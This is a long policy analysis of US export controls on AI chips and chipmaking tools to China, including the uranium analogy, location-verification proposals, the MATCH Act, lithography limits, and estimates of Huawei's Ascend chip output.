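This is a good reply to Amodei, because graphics cards have many ordinary uses and atomic bombs have none. It is weaker against the uranium comparison, because many people who support nuclear power would still object to a private individual owning 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Most of the billion people also own products that the export controls don't cover. The October 2023 limits did cover the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, but the company soon offered a slightly slower version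 for China. A student with a gaming card and a company with 100,000 H200s both own Nvidia processors, but only the company could train a model like Mythos.

Huang also argued at Stanford that China's military would avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. That may be true of weapons systems, where an army fears sabotage, but Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese universities with close ties to the military industry acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100, according to public documents. A seller of reactor fuel can learn a good deal about its purpose from the enrichment level, but a seller of A100s can't tell from the chip whether it will be used for weather forecasts or missile design.

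"We're not enriched uranium," he told Patel, in his best objection to the comparison. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." If China can make enough good chips, refusing to sell it American ones mostly shifts sales to Chinese companies. Nuclear history suggests that the difference between chips and uranium is one of degree. Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich uranium despite the controls, but it took them years. How long chip controls can delay China depends on the number and quality of chips its factories can produce.

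### A uranium policy that expects rivals to have AI

"Superintelligence Strategy", the best-known paper to recommend treating chips like uranium, supports Amodei's position less than it seems to. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", but mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They think all governments, including China's, share an interest in this.

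For great powers, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence similar to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. It predicts that if one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the United States and China.

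Hendrycks and colleagues support export controls, and give the example of a company in Singapore that illegally sends its chips on to China. But they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, the large lead that Amodei wants could provoke an attack before anyone has time to use the lead carefully. Amodei could reply that sabotage is harder than they suppose, or that a small lead would provoke China too. Either way, someone can fully accept the comparison between chips and uranium and still reject how Amodei wants to use a lead.

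### Selling under safeguards

The United States has already had to decide whether to sell nuclear technology to China. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply four power reactors and share the technology behind them, which Chinese engineers later used to develop a larger reactor of their own. In 2018 Washington tightened its rules on nuclear exports to China, saying that China was diverting civilian technology to military use. Huang could cite the sale as proof that even nuclear technology can go to China under conditions, while control advocates could point to the larger Chinese reactor and the alleged military diversion as reasons to restrict exports.

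Safeguards for chips would start with knowing where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues want exporters to apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, sealed cameras would monitor the racks between visits, and someone would confirm that worn-out chips had been destroyed. They also want the chips to report their own location.

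A chip can do this by answering a message, or ping, from a server whose position is known. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. A chip in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler could make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and replying from a nearer machine. With several servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect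 an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but less useful near a border.

The Chip Security Act would write a version of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI ecosystem, which is also Huang's position.

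Its supporters argue that tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, says BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and looser ones that let smugglers get American chips. If BIS knew where the chips were, it could approve more sales abroad. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which buyers get the technology in return for accepting checks.

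The bill became weaker as it moved through Congress. By August 2025 the deadline was a year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version that let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. The department could require pings, or accept inspections or the exporting company's own assurances instead, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Act is now part of the defence bill awaiting final votes in Congress.

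Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, points out that the March text allows "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move or borrow chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by making some visits at short notice. The Commerce Department could do the same under the March text, but it would not have to.

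The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for this is a supporter of the bill. But the method needs only a clock, a protected key and a network connection, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the H100 already has security features that engineers could adapt for it.

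The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a more serious objection, that a built-in location check would give hackers a new way into the chips, including those in American and allied data centres. A chip that only answers pings gives an attacker little to exploit, but Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that switch themselves off in the wrong country or stop working without regular permission. An attacker who took over that system could shut down data centres everywhere. Foreign buyers might also dislike depending on Washington's permission to keep their machines running, and some would consider Huawei's chips instead.

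Location checks would help least with openly licensed sales to China. They can show that an H200 sold to a company in Malaysia has not moved to Shenzhen. But if BIS has licensed the H200 for Shenzhen, a location check would not reveal that it was training a model to attack American power grids. To prevent that, inspectors would have to know what the chip is computing, and Sastry and colleagues think that with current techniques such monitoring would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept from each other. China may not accept even location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking features in the H20. The uranium comparison is therefore a good argument for selling chips to countries that allow checks, but a much weaker one for selling them to China.

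## Why is there less dispute over lithography machines than over chips?

Huang's best objection to the uranium comparison was that China can make AI chips itself. How well it can make them depends on machines it still buys mostly from abroad. The most important is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Hardly anyone in Silicon Valley wants China to have the best scanners. The disputes are over older scanners, other chipmaking tools and repairs, where three large Valley companies have billions of dollars at stake.

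### How light limits a chip

The finest line that a scanner can print follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. In air it cannot exceed 1, but engineers reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which is why they call the method immersion lithography. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the quality of the resist and the shape of the light beam. For evenly spaced lines it cannot fall below 0.25. The physical limits are therefore:

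- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres;
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10 nanometres.

Factories work slightly above these limits. ASML rates its best immersion scanners at 38 nanometres and its standard EUV machines at 13.

EUV light is very hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to run in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre. A country that wants to copy the machine also has to match what suppliers like Zeiss can make.

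### Printing one layer several times

A name like "seven-nanometre" is a marketing label and doesn't refer to any particular measurement. In TSMC's first process of that name, the finest wires repeat every 40 nanometres, and the ridges that form the transistors repeat every 30. An immersion scanner prints 38-nanometre lines separated by 38-nanometre gaps, so its pattern repeats every 76 nanometres, which is too coarse for either the wires or the ridges.

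Engineers have two ways around this limit. They can divide the pattern between two masks, print and etch every second line, then coat the silicon again and print the lines in between. They must align the second set with the first to within a few nanometres. Or they can print one set of lines, cover the sides of each line with a thin film, and dissolve the original lines. This leaves two thin walls where each line stood, so the pattern repeats every 38 nanometres. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 19 nanometres, and further exposures trim the walls to the right shape.

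TSMC used such methods to make seven-nanometre chips in 2018, before it adopted EUV, and SMIC later used them to make chips for Huawei. SMIC has since developed a slightly finer process, which Huawei used for a phone processor in late 2025. So DUV can make chips at seven nanometres and slightly below.

Splitting a layer among several masks takes more time and spoils more chips. Every pass adds a round of coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and measuring. A factory that uses four masks for a layer ties up its scanner for four times as long, so it needs more scanners for the same output. Faults also accumulate. If a chip needs 25 extra steps and each step spoils 1% of the chips, only 78% will survive (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78), before counting any other fault. Intel tried to reach a similar density without EUV, and its ten-nanometre chips arrived in volume about three years late.

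Denying China EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips more expensive and scarcer there, but not impossible to make. It also makes the number of DUV scanners in Chinese factories very important, which is why the argument in Washington has moved on to DUV.

### What China can still buy

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands began restricting exports of some DUV machines in 2023. But China can still buy other DUV machines, mostly for making older kinds of chips, and ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue there.

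American rules on other tools depend largely on what the factory makes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, BIS restricts one type of etching machine for plants that make processors finer than the 16/14-nanometre generation, working memory finer than 18 nanometres, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. A plant that makes older chips can buy the same machine. This allows ordinary trade to continue, but BIS has to know what each factory makes, and Chinese companies can buy restricted machines through a subsidiary or a front company.

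Repairs are a bigger gap in the controls. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* points out that chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance and a steady supply of parts, so the machines China already owns could gradually deteriorate under a ban on servicing. The United States bars its own companies from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but the Biden administration never got its allies to adopt equally strict rules. Controls on components are also uneven. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the possibility of controls on the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy for their own machines, but according to ChinaTalk, nothing had come of it by April 2026.

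### Why almost nobody defends EUV sales

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that there is "very little debate" about the controls on chipmaking equipment. He suspected that a few people in the Trump administration would love to sell EUV machines to China but could not say so. He also thought people were arguing about chips only because these controls had succeeded. If Chinese factories could make good AI chips in large numbers, withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little.

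Huang's case for selling chips also does not apply to lithography machines, so people who accept it can still oppose selling the machines to China. He argues that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is not buying from Huawei. But selling a lithography machine to a Chinese factory helps Huawei get more chips made, which makes it a stronger competitor to Nvidia.

There is little commercial pressure from inside the United States because no American company sells advanced scanners. ASML bought the last sizeable one, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001.

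Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, goes further than Smith and asks whether AI chip exports are "a red herring". China's compute depends on how many chips it can buy and how many it can make, and he thinks Washington has focused on limiting purchases and neglected production. In his view, Chinese factories could not make even the small numbers of advanced chips they produce today without foreign tools that the United States could control. He calls those tools Washington's most important lever.

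Whether sales of chips or of lithography machines matter more depends on the time period. A shipment of H200s adds to China's compute within months. A lithography machine takes much longer to install and bring into full production, but it can then print chips for twenty years, so the machines matter more over a decade. Someone who expects the decisive AI models to arrive in 2027 or 2028, as Amodei does, has reason to worry most about chip sales.

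Smith's claim is accurate for EUV but too broad for chipmaking equipment as a whole. The trade association ITI opposed the MATCH Act's limits on machines, and equipment makers had been objecting to controls for years.

### The Valley's toolmakers

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, and all three are based in or near Silicon Valley. Applied is best known for machines that deposit thin films, Lam for machines that etch them, and KLA for inspection. Without access to EUV lithography machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest layers in several passes. This takes more deposition, etching and inspection, which gives the factories more reason to buy American tools.

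Together the companies had $19 billion of revenue in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. Shipments from the companies' factories elsewhere in Asia do not count as American exports.

SEMI, the trade body for chip equipment makers, set out the industry's main complaint in August 2020, after BIS tightened its rules on Huawei. According to I-Connect007's *SEMI Releases Statement on New U.S. Export Control Regulations*, it said that even the earlier, narrower rules had created "unique disincentives to purchase U.S.-origin semiconductor equipment". It warned that the new ones would eventually harm national security by weakening American industry. When BIS extended the controls in October 2023, SEMI (2023) was milder, recognising the government's security aims but pointing to the risks of "unilateral and broad controls".

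If unilateral American controls stop Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron in Japan may be able to sell it one instead. The factory then gets its machine, and Lam loses the sale. Advocates of controls accept this, and the MATCH Act's sponsors say that allied companies have been filling the gap that American rules leave. The sponsors conclude that the allies should adopt the same rules, but a toolmaker could just as well conclude that Washington should relax its own.

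The toolmakers also argue that lost sales leave them less money for research. Designing the next generation of machines costs billions of dollars, and China has been one of their largest markets. This argument would be more persuasive in a slump, but in late 2026 the AI boom is keeping demand strong. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML's quarterly profit rose to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. China's share of ASML's sales was shrinking at the time. American toolmakers sell to many of the same factories, so they can probably replace some of their Chinese revenue while the boom lasts.

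The loss of customers to Chinese toolmakers may be harder to reverse. The Chinese companies Naura and AMEC already sell machines for depositing and etching films, and every order that Applied or Lam has to refuse gives them money and practice. At the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, domestic suppliers dominated the floor while Applied and ASML kept a low profile, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls*. A trade fair is weak evidence of market share, but Reuters also reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. American toolmakers would therefore lose business in China even without American controls, though probably more slowly.

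### The MATCH Act

The bipartisan Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to end the mismatch between American and allied rules. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office, describes the act's three main parts.

The bill would ban sales of "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot make for itself, to any factory in the country, whatever chips it produces. Factories under American or allied control would be exempt. A countrywide ban would spare BIS from finding out what each buyer really makes. It would also stop sales to plants that make only older chips.

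It would also name five companies: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers ChangXin and Yangtze Memory. All their factories, subsidiaries and affiliates would face restrictions on equipment, parts and technical support. BIS already restricts some of these companies through the Entity List, but it can grant licences or change the list. Once the names are in a statute, only Congress can remove them. According to Tom's Hardware, a subsidiary created next year would be restricted automatically.

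Under the bill, government agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories concerned, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would use the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, as nearly every advanced tool does. ASML's EUV light source, for instance, comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. The bill includes a national security waiver in case the talks need more time.

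The countrywide ban introduced on 2 April covered immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold silicon (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Two weeks later the sponsors circulated a revised draft that dropped the etching machines, a market that Lam and Tokyo Electron dominate, and softened the rules on servicing licences. That left only DUV scanners, which come from the Netherlands and Japan, under the countrywide ban. American toolmakers would still lose sales to the five named companies, but the revision removed the part of the ban that hit them most directly.

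The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Stanciuc reported in November that a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill. The Dutch government believes a country should set its own export rules. That does not commit it to selling more to China, and it has already restricted EUV and some DUV machines under Dutch law. But it imposed both restrictions under American pressure, and the bill's supporters think that without a deadline it will always stop short of what Washington wants.

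The MATCH Act's prospects changed quickly in early December. On the 3rd, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, then said that the act was too broad and might slip to 2027. But AIAIAI.FYI reported that the compromise defence bill of the 8th still included it. If the defence bill becomes law before the end of the year, the allies' deadline will fall around mid-2027.

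### The threat of rare earths

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. In mid-2025, it used this position to get the United States to drop its licence requirement for chip design software.

A larger clash followed that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Applied Materials told investors it expected the rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million in its next financial year. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which covered even some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Both governments suspended their measures after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month.

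Any new limit on machines could provoke the same response. The toolmakers are vulnerable, since ASML's scanners use powerful magnets to position the silicon. The allies are vulnerable too. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant and carmakers ran short of simple chips.

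Schneider thinks retaliation is less likely if Congress acts instead of the president. Trump could tell Xi that the law leaves him no choice, so Beijing would gain less by pressuring him. Both American retreats in 2025 lend this some support, because they concerned measures that the administration could drop by itself. But the waiver in the MATCH Act weakens the argument. If the president can give the Dutch and Japanese more time, Beijing has a reason to press him to do so. It can also threaten the allies directly, since they could hold out past the deadline and force Washington to decide how hard to push them.

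The risk should fall as other countries build their own refineries and magnet factories, though that will take years. A government that expects to need strict machine controls therefore has good reason to pay for those plants first.

### Would a ban speed up China's own machines?

ASML makes the same kind of argument about scanners that Huang makes about chips. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

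That is a strong motive to oppose the bill, but ASML can absorb the loss better than most companies. Its EUV machines are sold out through 2028, according to *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026). ASML could presumably shift some of the engineers and parts it uses for China's DUV scanners to other customers' orders.

Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the same month that Chinese scanner makers had not made significant progress and lacked drive. This fits with Dassen's warning. A ban would give Chinese suppliers the customers they need to help find the faults in their scanners, because a Chinese factory that can buy a reliable scanner from ASML has little reason to struggle with a worse local one.

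China has tried to build competitive scanners since at least 2002, when the state-backed company SMEE was founded in Shanghai. For most of that time, Chinese factories could buy freely from ASML. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese equivalent of ASML's immersion scanners in volume production. The lack of a Chinese rival while foreign machines were available supports Dassen, but twenty years of trying also shows how hard the machines are to make.

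There are signs that this is changing. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng. In October 2026 Sirois wrote in *China's Mid-Tier Emergence Threatens ASML Over the Next 3-5 Years* that a state-owned company had begun mass-producing scanners of the kind ASML sells in China. Neither Sirois nor Fouquet, who had dismissed his Chinese rivals about a week earlier, is neutral, since Sirois was writing an investment column and Fouquet has shareholders to reassure. The test will be whether SMIC uses the machines for its finest layers, where each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

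China is much further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The lack of good mirrors was one of the main obstacles.

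If those dates are right, refusing to sell China EUV machines will have held it back for more than ten years. A ban on DUV machines would have less time to work, and it would be weaker from the start because Chinese factories already own many of them. Most of its effect would come from cutting off servicing and spare parts, and it would do little if a Chinese immersion scanner good enough for seven-nanometre chips arrived first.

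## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

SMIC can make seven-nanometre chips with the DUV scanners it already owns, and both sides of the dispute base part of their case on how many AI chips it can produce this way. Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China has "plenty of logic" and plenty of memory, that Huawei ships chips in the millions, and that cheap electricity lets Chinese companies make up for slow chips by running more of them. Patel cited estimates that China can produce 10% as much compute as the United States. Most estimates from analysts who have counted the chips and memory are lower, between 1% and 5%.

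### Mainstream chips and AI chips

Huang said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips and has more capacity than it needs. Chinese factories made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). But most of these are simpler or older designs for products such as cars and household appliances. Even a high count of Huawei's Ascend AI chips for that year, about 800,000, is equal to one for every 600,000 integrated circuits China made.

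Only a small part of SMIC's capacity can make AI chips. SMIC reported a total of about 1.12 million wafers (silicon discs) a month in September 2026, counted as if each were eight inches wide, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), forecast 60,000 twelve-inch wafers a month for 2026 at seven nanometres and below, which is about 12% of SMIC's total by area.

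Huang also pointed out that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history. Huawei sells phones and network equipment too, so its revenue is a poor guide to its output of AI chips.

### Enough processors, too little memory

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, combines eight stacks of HBM with two processor dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls, enough to supply it through 2024 and 2025. SMIC has been expanding its advanced capacity, which Patel and colleagues estimated at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on those lines.

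Many dies don't work, and large ones fail most often, because each is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

In an example from the research institute Epoch AI, if 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same defect density leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies, roughly the size Huawei chose for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would produce more than three times as many working ones.

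The smaller dies make the Ascend 950 slower than its predecessor, the 910C, with a TPP of 8,000 against about 12,500. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, Chris McGuire took the drop as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. SMIC is also slow, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

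Still, Huang's claim about logic holds up fairly well, since SMIC could make more dies than Huawei can use, but his claim about memory does not. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024 took effect, including 7 million from Samsung in the last month. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The Chinese government also seems to consider memory the main problem. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks it asked the US to loosen the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC.

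Huawei's output rose, although SemiAnalysis had expected it to fall in 2026. SemiAnalysis predicted that the HBM stockpile would run out around the end of 2025, and that ChangXin would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends. Output rose partly because the stockpile lasted longer than expected and partly because Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that doesn't use HBM. It probably uses LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, which ChangXin makes in large quantities.

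LPDDR is slow, and the 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C. This matters less when a model processes a user's prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It matters much more when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again and again. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for a second version, the 950DT, which is meant for generating answers.

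Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of the 950DTs in 2026. That may be too high. On 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

### Why the counts differ

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that it expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips to be made that year. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000.

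Some of the disagreement is about what to count. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting each die as a chip roughly doubles the number. SemiAnalysis also counted chips with dies from TSMC. The Commerce Department may have left those out because TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, which would explain much of the gap.

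McGuire worked out two cases to account for the uncertainty. His median case starts from the high end of the public estimates for 2025, and his high case doubles it. Epoch AI calculated its figure for 2026 by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source and dividing the total by the amount each type of chip needs.

| Estimate of Ascend output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
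| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | | |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The agreement on 800,000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes the Huawei figures in its chip sales data from other analysts and bases its memory forecasts on SemiAnalysis's numbers. The figure of 1.5 million for 2026 has some separate support, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many.

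If these counts are right, Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025 combined. Huang's "millions" was an exaggeration in April 2026, though total output from 2024 through 2026 should be close to 3 million by the end of the year.

### A year of Ascends, converted into H100s

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert output into H100 equivalents by multiplying the number of each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 does about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half the H100's rate, so two of them count as one H100. The 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100.

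Running a finished model often depends more on memory, so the table repeats the calculation with memory bandwidth. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, the 910C 3.2, the 950PR 1.6 and the 950DT 4. The chip counts are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

| Chip | Number | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100 equivalents by speed | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | H100 equivalents by bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
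| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 | 0.48 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 | 0.96 | 410,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 | 1.19 | 380,000 |
| Huawei total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 | | 1.15 million |
| Nvidia total | 5.9 million | | 23 million | | about 20 million |

Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4% as much computing power and nearly 6% as much memory bandwidth. The two percentages differ mostly because of Nvidia's newer chips. The B300, for instance, does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads its memory only twice as fast.

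These figures are based on the chips' theoretical performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, McGuire writes, which would lower Huawei's speed-based total by nearly 90,000. Including other companies would not raise China's share either. McGuire calculated that the Chinese designer Cambricon might add 12% to Huawei's computing power, while Google's chips alone would add 34% to Nvidia's.

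The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts lower output from Huawei than Epoch AI does. It estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the whole United States in 2026, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. That comparison is broader than Epoch AI's, which covers only Nvidia.

Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of one tenth is therefore too high for what China produces. It may be closer for what Chinese companies can use, because they also have foreign chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that these include more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Elsewhere in the same interview, Huang implied an even lower figure for China when he said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else.

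Even a small share can provide a lot of computing power. At the end of 2025, the largest data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire put at about 275,000 H200s. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so Huawei's output for 2026 would, on paper, match the computing power of three such centres. This supports Huang's claim that China could train a model like Anthropic's Mythos if it combined enough of its chips, but not his suggestion that compute no longer holds China back.

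### Joining slower chips together

Huang said "energy's free" and asked why China could not use four or ten times as many chips. Huawei does roughly this. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system has 72 chips in one rack. McGuire thinks Huawei cannot catch up, but he agrees in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that worse chips can be combined "to a point".

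SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts of power, compared with 145 for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. The CloudMatrix does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

China has enough electricity for that. At the CloudMatrix's rate of power use, all the Ascend chips made in 2026 would need about 1.6 gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's output for the year would take about 43 gigawatts, just over 1% of China's generating capacity. It would also take 46 million Ascend 950s, or 30 times as many chips as Huawei is making. Huang is right that electricity won't stop China, but he doesn't address the shortage of chips.

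Electricity is also only part of the cost. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic but about the same memory bandwidth. Smith questioned Huang's argument by asking why customers pay so much for Nvidia's chips if many slow chips are as good as a few fast ones. American companies pay partly because they are short of power, as Huang said, but the extra arithmetic per dollar would be a reason to want the faster chip even if electricity were free.

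Networking is harder to judge. The 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can all send data to one another at once at 900 gigabytes a second each, but the speed drops to 100 outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix is slower than Nvidia's rack, at 400 gigabytes a second per chip, but it keeps up that speed among 384 chips, over five times as many.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. It has 128 computing racks and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap*. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, so data going to a distant chip must cross shared links that may be congested.

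Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's suit this arrangement because each chip can hold a few of the sub-networks, and the messages between them are very small. Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei competes best, which fits Huang's remark that "Huawei is a networking company". But Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast distant parts of a SuperPoD can exchange data.

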